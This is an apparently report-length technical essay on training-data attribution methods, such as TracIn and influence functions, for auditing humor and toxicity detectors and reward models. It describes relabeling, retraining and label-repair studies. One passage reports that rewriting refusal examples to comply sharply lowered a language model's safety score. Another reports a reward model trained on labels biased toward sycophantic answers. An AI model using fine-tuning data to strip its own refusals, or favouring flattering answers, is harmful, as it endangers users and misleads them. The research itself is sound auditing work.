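Many implementations use only the gradients of the last layer to save computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that these gradients are misleading because nearly every training example affects the same parameters, and the gradients from different examples largely cancel out. The parameters hardly change, but each gradient still adds to an example's influence score. In a small news classifier, 102 such parameters received more total gradient than the roughly 21,000 others outside the word embeddings, yet changed only a sixth as much. Yeh and colleagues instead apply TracIn to the word embeddings, the first layer, where there is less cancellation.

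Researchers tested influence rankings on a BERT-based toxicity detector trained on 50,000 comments. For 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the training comments that most supported or most opposed the correct label, then retrained the model ten times for each setting. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the correct label.

| Method | Supporting comments removed | Opposing comments removed |
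|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008 | +0.014 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | +0.023 |
| Word overlap, combined with loss | −0.067 | +0.063 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | +0.149 |

With RoBERTa, the word-embedding method was again ahead of last-layer TracIn, but its effects were much smaller, at −0.030 and +0.033.

Simple word overlap did far better than either last-layer method, so much of the influence in a toxicity detector seems to come from shared vocabulary. When Yeh and colleagues kept the word embeddings fixed and considered only the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment, the effects of the word-embedding method shrank to −0.018 and +0.026. Someone auditing a humor classifier therefore has good reason to suspect that offensive jokes rank high because of words they share with the test joke.

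The word-embedding method can help check this, because its score is a sum over the words that both texts contain. For one pair of comments with a total score of −9.2, the word "lazy" contributed −7.6. When the same training comment was paired with a different test comment, most of the score came from "end". An auditor could use this breakdown to see whether an insult or a harmless word like "girlfriend" links two jokes.

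The first layer is not always the best one for computing influence scores. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to eight language datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer poorly predicted how well its scores worked. Early and middle attention layers worked best in a 7-billion-parameter model, while later ones worked best in RoBERTa-Large. With Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random.

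The way Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores also mattered. For the 7-billion-parameter model, TracIn on the final classifier layer rose from 12th place to joint first when each test example voted for the least influential training examples instead of contributing to an average score. The humor study's use of BERT's last four layers is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but its result should be checked with other layers and with voting.

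### What the scores leave out

An influence ranking of the labeled jokes and tweets doesn't cover BERT's pretraining text, so it can't reveal an association between women and ridicule that came from that text.

Suppose a pretrained model has a loss of 0.4 on an offensive joke, and training on the labeled texts lowers it to 0.1. TracIn divides this drop of 0.3 among the labeled texts. It does not explain why the loss was only 0.4 before that training, which may be because the model had already learned to associate insults with humor.

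The humor detector's word embeddings and first eight layers were frozen after pretraining, so the labeled jokes could not create or remove associations stored there. The later layers could still learn to use those associations. An auditor can calculate gradients for the frozen layers, but the resulting influence scores would describe parameter changes that never happened during training.

The gap is probably wider for prompting, which uses what BERT learned in pretraining about the words "funny" and "normal". An auditor can test this by giving the prompted model pairs of texts with and without an insult before any training on labeled jokes. If the insult raises the probability of "funny", offense was already a cue before that training, and an influence ranking with no offensive examples near the top would not rule this out.

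### What survives in an average

A claim that one joke led the detector to call a particular text humorous depends on a single influence score. A different random seed, layer or method could overturn the claim. The average offense score of many influential examples is more reliable because it doesn't depend on every example being ranked correctly.

Suppose the truly most influential jokes are 0.5 points more offensive than other humorous texts. If only 40% of a list is correct and the rest are random humorous texts, the list will still be about 0.2 points more offensive than the same-label baseline. Random errors shrink a real difference but don't tend to create one. The fine-tuned humor detector's excess offensiveness is therefore hard to attribute to such errors, but the prompted detector may lack a clear excess only because its ranking was poor.

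Averaging does not remove errors that are correlated with offensiveness. If long texts or texts about women rank too high, and these texts are more offensive, a longer list will still contain too many offensive examples. The lists for different test texts come from the same training run, so they can share its errors. Repeating the audit with several seeds, with relative influence, and with a method that doesn't use gradients would show whether the excess of offensive examples depends on one of these choices.

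A reliable average also doesn't predict the effect of deleting the whole list. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of groups because the effect of removing a single example may be lost in the noise of retraining. But Bae and colleagues found that the error from assuming the model responds linearly rises sharply as more examples are removed. Finding out how the detector would behave without the offensive jokes requires training it without them.

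## What happens when the suspect examples are removed or changed

A developer can remove or change chosen examples and retrain the detector to measure directly the effect that influence scores only estimate. The result doesn't depend on damping or on a choice of layer, and it covers the whole group of examples at once. As a control, the developer can remove other texts instead and check whether the effect is just as large.

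### The two retraining tests in Li's thesis

Li tested the influence scores themselves. For each of 50 test texts, Li removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the fine-tuned detector, and recorded how its confidence in the correct label changed.

| Examples removed | Change in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random draw from those with positive scores | −6.57 (±2.86) |
| Random draw from those with negative scores | +1.02 (±0.61) |
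| Those with scores closest to zero | +0.29 (±0.68) |
| Random draw from all examples | −1.17 (±0.87) |

The signs are as expected, which is encouraging because Bae and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores of single examples and the effects of retraining from scratch. But Li drew examples at random from all those with positive scores, so the test does little to show whether the highest-scoring examples are ranked in the right order.

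Part of the 6.57 points may also come from a change in the balance of labels. Ten percent of the training set is 153 texts. If they were all jokes, 613 jokes and 763 other texts would remain, which would lower the odds of "humorous" in the training data by 20%. That alone could reduce a confidence of 90% to about 88%. A fairer control would remove random examples with the same label as the test text.

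In the other test, on offense, Li took the training texts with an offense score above 1 and picked the 100 with the highest total influence on the 50 test texts. Li trained one detector without these texts, another without 100 random texts, and a third with the gender words swapped in the 100 influential texts. Li then compared the detectors' accuracy and F1, a measure that penalizes both missed jokes and false alarms.

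Removing the influential texts lowered both measures by about 2%, compared with about 1% for removing random texts. Swapping gender words made almost no difference, so Li called swapping a promising way to debias the detector.

The gap between the two removals is small. One percentage point is about four of the 383 test texts, and Li reports no repeated runs for this comparison. The targeted removal is also unbalanced by label again. Texts with offense scores above 1 are probably almost all jokes, so removing them took away about 13% of the jokes, while the random removal took roughly 50 texts with each label.

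A more serious problem is that Li measured only how well the detectors recognized humor, not whether they relied less on offense. Because offensive texts in the test set are mostly jokes too, successful debiasing could lower accuracy, while a change that had no effect on the detector would leave accuracy unchanged. The result for gender swapping could therefore mean either that it reduced the reliance on offense without hurting accuracy or that it didn't reduce the reliance at all.

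Swapping probably leaves much of the problem in place, because a joke about slapping a woman becomes a joke about slapping a man and is still labeled "humorous". The detector may learn less about contempt for women, but it can still learn that contempt signals a joke. Li could have checked this without further training by running the detectors on offensive texts that aren't jokes.

### Why the effects of single examples don't add up

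Picking the 100 texts with the highest scores assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using five datasets and logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The examples in a group shared a feature, belonged to the same cluster, or had a high influence on the same test example.

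The predicted and actual effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, so the sums ranked the groups well, but they usually underestimated the size of the effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the predicted effect of a group can have the wrong sign. They left open whether their findings extend to neural networks.

In another of their experiments, on texts about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labeled by one automatic rule. Rules that labeled more texts had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Each rule gave all its texts the same label, so removing a large group shifted the balance of labels. This improved results for one label and worsened them for the other. Removing 100 jokes from the humor data could have a similar effect.

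Near-duplicates are one reason for the underestimates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived an exact formula for linear regression. If the training data contains c identical copies of an example, removing all of them has this many times the effect of removing one:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one copy pulls the model's prediction for that example toward its own label. With ten copies, removing all of them has about 12 times the effect of removing one if the leverage is 0.02, and 46 times the effect if it is 0.08. Any copies that remain limit how much the prediction changes. Similar sexist jokes could behave the same way, so each joke might rank near the middle even though removing all of them would have a large effect.

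Hu and colleagues show that removing two examples can change the prediction less than removing only one of them, even when each has a positive effect on its own.

These interactions make it hard to find the most influential group. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example of a line fitted to five points. Removing one of the points changes the slope more than removing any other, so a search that removes points one at a time starts with it. But the group of three whose removal changes the slope most doesn't include that point, and none of its members stands out alone. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since checking all groups of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

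Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this for a single coefficient in certain linear models. The effect of removing a group on the coefficient is a fraction, with the group's pull on the coefficient on top and the remaining data's resistance at the bottom. Their algorithm guesses the largest possible value of this fraction, calls it η, and gives each example the score

pull + η · resistance

The method takes the k examples with the highest scores, replaces η with that group's actual effect, and repeats until the group stops changing. The result is the best possible group of size k.

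BERT has no such guarantee. A more general remedy is to retrain and recompute the scores after each removal. Hu and colleagues found that this selected more influential groups than a single ranking did, including for a small neural network, where they averaged over five training runs. But it would not solve the five-point example, because the search can't undo its first removal.

### The smallest set that flips a prediction

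The search that Yang and colleagues used to find the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction has four steps:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for the test text.
2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal would push the prediction furthest toward the other label come first.
3. Add up the estimated changes from the top until the total is large enough to flip the prediction. If it never is, the search has failed.
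4. Update the model's parameters approximately, as if the set were gone, recompute the estimates, and look for a smaller set inside it. Repeat until the set stops shrinking.

The search took 2.3 passes on average. The table shows the results for simple classifiers that used BERT's representations as input. The percentages are shares of all test texts, but the average set size covers only the texts for which the search found a set.

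| Task | Training texts | Search found a set | Retraining flipped the prediction | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 68% | 569 |

The last step makes the sets smaller but less reliable. Without it, the hate-speech sets averaged 546 texts, and retraining flipped 49% of the predictions instead of 44%.

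For many test texts, removing a few dozen training examples was enough to reverse the classifier's prediction, including some high-confidence predictions. In one case, human graders gave a top grade to an essay about a brave cyclist, but the classifier did not. Removing a single training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have reversed the classifier's decision.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these sets to contest automatic decisions by arguing that the examples are mislabeled or irrelevant. They also point out that different sets may flip the same prediction and that the set may depend on the random seed. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the smallest set of examples to relabel instead of remove.

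If removing a small set of training examples would change a prediction, the prediction is fragile, but offensive content may not be the reason. In a humor audit, it would help to search for such a set among only the offensive jokes, then among only the inoffensive ones. If removing 20 offensive jokes would stop the detector from classifying a hostile statement as humorous, but the same change would require removing 200 inoffensive jokes, the offensive jokes probably matter because of something they have in common.

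### Changing the training instead of the data

Developers can also keep every example and train the model to treat offensive and inoffensive ones alike. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, do this by turning influence scores into something the model has to get right. They pick a training text as a probe, along with a few training examples that share both its label and its spurious signal, and a few that share only its label. If the model ignores the spurious signal, both groups should have about the same influence on the probe. The method therefore adds a loss:

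(average influence of the first group − average influence of the second group)²

Training steps alternate between lowering the usual loss and lowering this one. The influence score is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths.

One of the two experiments used 1,500 sentences, which BERT had to classify as short or long. Han and Tsvetkov put the word "Negative" before 90% of the short sentences and "Positive" before 90% of the long ones, and reversed the words for the rest. In the test set, the words matched the length only half the time, so they didn't help predict it. The other experiment used a grammatical task in which the first word of the sentence was a misleading clue. The table gives average test accuracy over five seeds.

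| Training method | Sentence length | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Influence tuning, final layer only | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning without the misleading words | 85.0% | not tested |

Adversarial training penalizes a model if its internal representation reveals the spurious signal. On the grammar task, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of eight points, but the gain was not statistically significant, so results must have varied a lot between seeds.

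On sentence length, influence tuning also reduced the average difference in influence between the two groups from 0.093 to 0.035. The difference was 0.019 without the misleading words. The drop alone is weak evidence, because the method trains the model to reduce this difference. Accuracy on data where the misleading clue no longer works is more convincing.

Influence tuning requires knowing which examples carry the spurious signal. The offense scores in the humor data already identify them. Han and Tsvetkov still saw gains when only 5% of the training set had labels for the spurious signal, though they excluded runs that failed to learn the training data. The shortage of offensive texts that aren't jokes is a harder problem, because a non-humorous probe would have few offensive examples with the same label to compare.

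### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

In language models, deleting influential examples often has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to select 1,600 of 64,000 training examples, each an instruction with a response. They then compared deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and replacing their responses. They kept the order of the training data fixed and applied the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

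Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing more examples didn't help. Replacing the responses with refusals worked much better. The largest model originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. It declined 50% after the responses were replaced in random examples, 60% after they were replaced in examples from the top of the influence ranking, and 63% after they were replaced in examples from the bottom.

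Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast for harmful requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the largest model's safety score on one benchmark only from 0.84 to 0.83, while rewriting their responses to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.63.

Rewriting is therefore a promising way to repair a model but a poor test of what the model relied on. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, which is why rewriting even random examples had a large effect. Rewriting examples chosen by influence scores worked better than rewriting random ones, which shows that the scores can help identify useful examples to rewrite, but not that the original responses caused the behavior. For a humor detector, rewriting could mean removing the insult from a joke and keeping the rest.

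In a July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee describe similarly weak effects of deletion. They removed training data that showed a trait, such as bold type, a liberal lean or the phrase "your feelings are valid", but retraining without it often changed the model's behavior very little. A reader reported a quick replication in which taking the bold type out of the right examples did help, but the reader also measured a different starting rate of bold type, so the setups may not have matched.

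Retraining without the suspect examples may have little effect on the classifier even if the original model relied on them, because similar examples or pretraining can make up for the loss. A retraining test needs to include a check for both.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A much better test than the one in the thesis would compare the humor detector trained on three sets: the full set, the set without 100 offensive jokes, and the set without 100 inoffensive jokes that match the offensive ones in source, length and, as far as possible, topic. The detector is small enough to make this practical. Both removals take out 100 jokes and nothing else, so they shift the balance of labels equally.

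The developer would train 20 detectors on each set, using the same 20 random seeds. At the speed assumed earlier for leave-one-out retraining, one run takes about 75 seconds, so all 60 runs would take about an hour and a quarter.

The test texts matter most. They should include offensive texts that aren't jokes and jokes that aren't offensive, because a detector that recognizes humor and one that recognizes offense give opposite answers on these. HaHackathon has few offensive non-jokes, but the sexist tweets that Li used for the sexism classifier could supply some, after human raters remove any meant to be funny. Inoffensive tweets from the same source would show whether the detector reacts to the offense or just to the tweets' style.

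With invented numbers, the shares of texts that the detectors call humorous might look like this:

| Training set | Offensive non-jokes | Inoffensive jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 40% | 92% |
| Without offensive jokes | 22% | 90% |
| Without matched inoffensive jokes | 37% | 86% |

Removing the offensive jokes lowers the share for offensive non-jokes by 18 points, while removing the inoffensive ones lowers it by only 3. The 15-point difference is the effect of interest. In the last column, removing the offensive jokes lowers the share less than removing the inoffensive ones does, which rules out the simpler explanation that losing the offensive jokes makes the detector more reluctant to call anything humorous.

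The developer needs to repeat the training runs with different seeds. If the share for offensive non-jokes varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 20 independent runs on each training set, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. The developer should also resample the test texts, since a few unusual tweets could produce the difference.

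Suppose instead that the full detector labels 40% of offensive non-jokes as humorous but only 5% of comparable inoffensive tweets, and that neither removal changes these rates. The detector responds to offensiveness, but it does so even without the 100 jokes. Repeating the test with 50 and 200 jokes would show whether similar jokes left in the training data had produced the same effect. If removing every offensive joke also changes nothing, pretraining is a likely source of the response.

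Another useful test would be to train the detector with 100 added offensive texts labeled "not humorous". If this also fails to lower the share of offensive non-jokes it classifies as humorous, the detector may be hard to change with this amount of data, and the failed removals are weak evidence about what it relied on.

To test the influence ranking, the developer could also remove the 50 offensive jokes with the highest influence scores and, separately, 50 equally offensive jokes with average influence scores. If both removals have the same effect, the developer could have chosen which jokes to remove by offense score alone.

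## Toxicity detectors trained on offensive text labeled harmless

A toxicity detector is meant to detect offensive text, so the training examples to look for are offensive texts labeled "harmless". Many of these texts are probably veiled offenses, because raters are more likely to miss a polite-sounding insult than a slur.

Standard datasets contain offensive text labeled harmless. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check of HateXplain, a collection of posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A detector's predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and considered 335 of the labels (17% of the test set) problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. The real share could be higher, since the reviewers didn't look at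 posts where the prediction matched the label, or lower, since people may reject a label too readily when they know a model predicted a different one.

Commercial detectors also miss a lot of veiled offense. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati, et al., 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024. Perspective API missed 55% of the offensive posts drawn from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and OpenAI's service missed 53%. The companies don't publish their training data, so it is unclear how many of these misses come from wrong labels.

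### From known misses to mislabeled training texts

Han and Tsvetkov (2020) started from a few veiled offenses that the detector Perspective API was known to miss and searched for the training texts behind the mistakes. They had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained a student model, a BERT-based detector that imitates Perspective. A developer who owns the detector can skip the student and search the real training data. The procedure also applies to other detectors, because a student can imitate any detector that returns a label.

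The student's training data came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus:

- 2,000 veiled offenses, which human raters found offensive to some group but which had low Perspective scores. Their average score was 0.17, the same as for 10,000 random Reddit posts.
- 8,000 posts that the raters found harmless, with the same average score.
- 2,000 openly offensive posts with scores above 0.8.

The student therefore learned from 10,000 texts labeled "harmless", a fifth of them wrongly. The procedure then had five steps:

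1. Train the student on all 12,000 posts with Perspective's labels.
2. Take 100 other veiled offenses as probes.
3. For each probe, compute how strongly each training text supports the wrong prediction, "harmless".
4. Average each training text's rank over all the probes and take the texts at the top.
5. Relabel these texts and train again.

The student model inherited Perspective's weakness at detecting veiled offenses. On new posts, it correctly classified 97.2% of the open offenses and 99.6% of the harmless texts, but only 1.2% of the veiled offenses.

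An auditor who used Perspective to score the top-ranked texts would have found nothing unusual, because the veiled offenses all had low scores. The offense scores used to audit a toxicity detector have to come from people or from a model that doesn't miss the same kinds of offense as the detector.

The table shows how many veiled offenses each method found among its top-ranked texts.

| Method | Top 500 | Top 1,000 | Top 2,000 |
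|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Embedding product | 162 | 303 | 570 |
| Training loss | 267 | 464 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 472 | 806 |
| Gradient product | 290 | 563 | 961 |

A reviewer using the gradient product would find 290 veiled offenses by reading 500 texts. Finding as many by reading at random would take about 1,450 texts. With 20 probes instead of 100, the gradient product still found 289 on average.

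### Correcting labels and flipping them

Han and Tsvetkov relabeled the top-ranked texts in two ways. Correcting gives each text the label that the human raters chose, which simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Flipping changes every label to "toxic" without review. For the gradient product's ranking, the table shows the retrained student's recall, which is the share of each kind of test text that it classified correctly.

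| Training labels | Veiled offenses | Harmless texts | Open offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Top 500 corrected | 10.4% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Top 500 flipped | 14.6% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Top 2,000 corrected | 37.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Top 2,000 flipped | 51.1% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| All labels correct | 76.0% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Correcting the labels of the top 2,000 texts fixed 961 labels, about half of the wrong ones, and gave about half the recall of fully correct labels. Flipping all 2,000 labels fixed the same 961 but also marked 1,039 harmless texts as toxic, 13% of the harmless training texts. The student then flagged 12.4% of the harmless test texts.

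On a real platform, where most posts are harmless, the flipped version's extra catches wouldn't justify its extra false alarms. Among 10,000 posts, 100 of them veiled offenses and the rest harmless, it would catch 51 offenses instead of 38 but wrongly flag about 1,230 harmless posts instead of 240. Some of the gain from flipping may come only from the detector flagging more texts of every kind. Lowering the score at which the original student flags a text could have a similar effect, but Han and Tsvetkov don't report that comparison.

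Even when trained on fully correct labels, the student missed 24% of the veiled offenses and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless texts. Some veiled offenses are hard for people to recognize too. Of those with more than one rating, 12.6% had at least one rater who did not call the text offensive.

### Plain training loss as a rival

Ranking the texts by training loss, which measures how badly the student predicts their labels, worked almost as well as influence functions, without probes or gradients. It found slightly more veiled offenses in the top 500 and slightly fewer in the longer lists. Correcting the top 2,000 texts gave a recall on veiled offenses of 26.7% with training loss and 28.0% with influence functions.

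Influence functions take much more compute. Han and Tsvetkov report 15 minutes for each pair of a training text and a probe, but they must mean 15 minutes per probe, because 1.2 million pairs would take 34 years. Even at that rate, 100 probes would take 25 hours. The gradient product takes less compute and clearly outperformed training loss, especially in the longer lists.

Loss probably works here because the student also learned from openly offensive posts labeled "toxic". The student predicts "toxic" for veiled offenses that resemble those posts, so their "harmless" labels produce a high loss.

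This explanation also suggests when ranking by loss should fail. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) planted wrong labels in the training data of BERT classifiers, removed the 20% of texts that each method found most suspicious, and retrained the classifiers. In one task, which was to sort web search snippets into eight topics, accuracy was 82.5% before the removal when the planted errors always turned one topic into the same other topic. Removing the texts with the lowest confidence in their given label, which amounts to ranking by loss, raised accuracy to 87.4%. Removing the texts picked by influence functions or TracIn lowered it to 81.7%.

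When Dang and colleagues mislabeled tight clusters of similar texts instead, ranking by loss lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0%, and influence functions left it almost unchanged. A model can confidently learn wrong labels that are consistent within a cluster, so its loss on those texts is low. A search by loss could also miss a set of similar veiled jokes all labeled "harmless". Comparing the model's internal representation of each text with those of a small held-out set worked better, raising accuracy to 81.5%.

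Another limitation of loss is that it produces the same list whatever the developer is looking for. With training-data attribution, a developer who knows that a detector misses antisemitic jokes could in principle use such jokes as probes to find more of them. Han and Tsvetkov's example isn't encouraging, though. For the probe about the chastity of wives, the gradient product ranked a remark hostile to gay people first, although influence functions picked out a misogynistic post. Han and Tsvetkov warn that the texts found may target different groups from the probe, or may not be toxic at all.

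### Why people have to review the list

Of the 500 texts that the gradient product ranked highest, 210 were harmless. That share would probably be much higher in practice, because veiled offenses are unlikely to make up a fifth of the texts labeled "harmless".

Suppose that 100,000 such texts include 1,000 veiled offenses, and that the ranking works as well as it did in the study, where the top 500 contained 14.5% of the veiled offenses and 2.6% of the harmless texts. The same rates would produce a list of 145 veiled offenses and about 2,600 harmless texts, so only about one text in 19 would be offensive. That is about five times the rate in a random sample, and a reviewer could work through the list. But flipping every label on it without review would create about 18 wrong labels for each one it corrected.

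### Repairing labels corrupted on purpose

*Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) introduces G-BAIR, which flips labels in small batches and retrains after each batch. Google researchers tested it on detectors that classify whether a remark would be acceptable in a friendly conversation. They built the detectors by prompt tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before each text. Because so few parameters are trained, TracIn needs little computation or storage.

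The researchers took 1,000 training texts, half of them offensive, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. In each of ten rounds, they trained the detector, collected its mistakes on 500 validation texts, and used TracIn to find the three most influential training texts for each mistake. They then flipped the labels of the 20 training texts that came up most often.

The table gives the results for remarks people wrote to fool a classifier. Average precision is 1 if the detector ranks every offensive remark above every acceptable one.

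| Model | Original labels | 30% flipped | After random relabeling | After G-BAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 base, 220 million parameters | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| T5 XXL, 11 billion | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The scores in the last two columns are the best from any round, so they are somewhat optimistic. The largest model lost little from the wrong labels and had less to regain. Deleting the suspect texts worked nearly as well as flipping their labels in a test on T5 base, and 300 validation texts were enough.

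The number of wrong labels G-BAIR found is less clear. The researchers report a score of 0.38 to 0.53, compared with about 0.20 for random choice. Their formula defines the score as the share of selected texts that had wrong labels, but random choice would then score 0.30. They explain the 0.20 as random choice finding 60 of the 300 wrong labels after ten rounds. If G-BAIR's score is also a share of the 300 wrong labels, it found 114 to 159 of them. With 200 flips and no text selected twice, 57% to 80% of the flips were correct.

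The experiment didn't include a ranking by training loss, so it doesn't show that the gradients were necessary. A comparison based on sentence meaning found hardly more wrong labels than chance.

Randomly flipped labels may also be easier to find than real labeling mistakes. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) ranks training examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. In a question-answering dataset, 94% of the planted wrong labels were in the top 30% of the ranking. But none of the wrong labels experts had found in a sample of 205 questions was in the top 20%. On Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, removing the 5% of comments with the highest self-influence raised accuracy only from 92.6% to 93.2%.

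Han and Tsvetkov's test is more realistic than flipping labels at random, because a widely used detector missed the veiled offenses in their data. But they left out offensive posts with mid-range Perspective scores, which probably made the mislabeled texts easier to separate from the rest.

### When the errors affect one group

Randomly flipping labels creates errors in both directions and in every group. But raters may overlook insults against one group more often than insults against others, and a detector trained on their labels would then protect that group less. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested whether influence functions can find such one-sided errors, but only in images.

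Jørgensen and colleagues relabeled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s, then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the model misclassified. Almost 90% of the relabeled 9s scored above one cutoff, compared with only 0.4% of the other images, so about 96% of the images above it had wrong labels. On chest X-rays, where they changed 20% of the positive labels for one disease to negative, the scores of relabeled and other images overlapped much more. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. They used only the last layer's curvature for this larger model, which may have made the scores less accurate.

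Veiled offense is probably more like the X-rays than the digits, because the correct label is often hard to see. A developer who tries this on text should count the errors found for each targeted group, since a ranking that works well overall could still miss most of the insults against one group.

### Relabeling hate speech with language models

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to four hate speech datasets in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*. They wrote 500 trusted texts with the help of GPT-4o, half of them harmful. When a BERT detector misclassified one, they looked for similar training texts that carried the label the detector had wrongly predicted. They called these training texts influential, but they measured only how similar the detector's internal representations of the texts were. This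 measure is much like the embedding product that did worst in Han and Tsvetkov's comparison.

Almohaimeed and colleagues then either dropped these texts or had GPT-4o relabel them. For a detector trained on a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, recall on a separate collection of veiled hate rose from 6% to 64% after dropping and to 57% after relabeling. But dropping removed half of the training data over 16 rounds, and they report no comparison with random removal. Removing mostly texts labeled harmless could by itself make a detector flag more texts.

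Other results suggest that this happened at least partly. For a detector trained on HateXplain, relabeling raised recall on the same collection from 70% to 82%, but F1 fell from 0.620 to 0.609 because false alarms increased. Almohaimeed and colleagues also caution that language models are less accurate than human experts at recognizing veiled hate.

Language models are now cheap enough that a developer may be able to check every label instead of using a ranking to choose some. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. This cost $28, while human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Three of four kinds of detector did better when trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set than on the human set. At GPT-5.2's price per comment, checking all 10,000 of Han and Tsvetkov's "harmless"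 texts would cost about $11.

Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With these two questions, GPT-5.2 marked 22% of the comments as hostile, compared with 30% when a single question covered both. It still marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did.

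Detectors trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They gave a probability above 0.9 to 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for detectors trained on human labels. Moderators who review only low-confidence decisions would miss more of these errors, so they should also check a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

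## Finding harmful training examples in systems built on large language models

Developers can also build a text classifier from a language model with billions of parameters. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small tables of numbers that are added to them. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only 42 million, compared with 28 million in the humor detector. The gradients are therefore not much larger, but each takes far more computation. Pretraining also accounts for more of what such a model has learned, so a ranking of the labeled examples leaves out more of what influenced it.

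Most research on harmful training data in large models is about chatbots, which write text instead of choosing a label. Their training examples are longer than a classifier's, and even a harmful answer consists mostly of harmless words. In pretraining data, toxic passages may be spread across so many documents that no short list of examples is responsible for the model's behavior. For these reasons, only some of the findings apply to classifiers.

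### Biased labels in reward models

The closest case to a text classifier is a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot can learn to write higher-scoring ones. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If the model gives the chosen answer a score of a and the rejected one a score of b, the loss is

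−log σ(a − b)

where σ is the logistic function from the worked example. When the chosen answer scores one point higher, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. In effect, this is a classifier with two labels, "first answer better" and "second answer better", so influence functions apply to it in the same way as to a humor detector.

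Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find biased labels in such data. They trained their reward model on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. To imitate raters who prefer long answers, they switched about 980 labels in favor of the longer answer. In a second version, they switched about 630 labels in favor of the more sycophantic answer, as judged by language models.

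They then built a validation set for each bias. One had 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short, and the other had 171 in which the better answer was helpful and free of flattery. They suspected the training comparisons that most raised the loss on these sets. For both biases, this method found the switched labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. Compressing each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB kept the search practical by reducing the storage for the full set from 2.4 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes.

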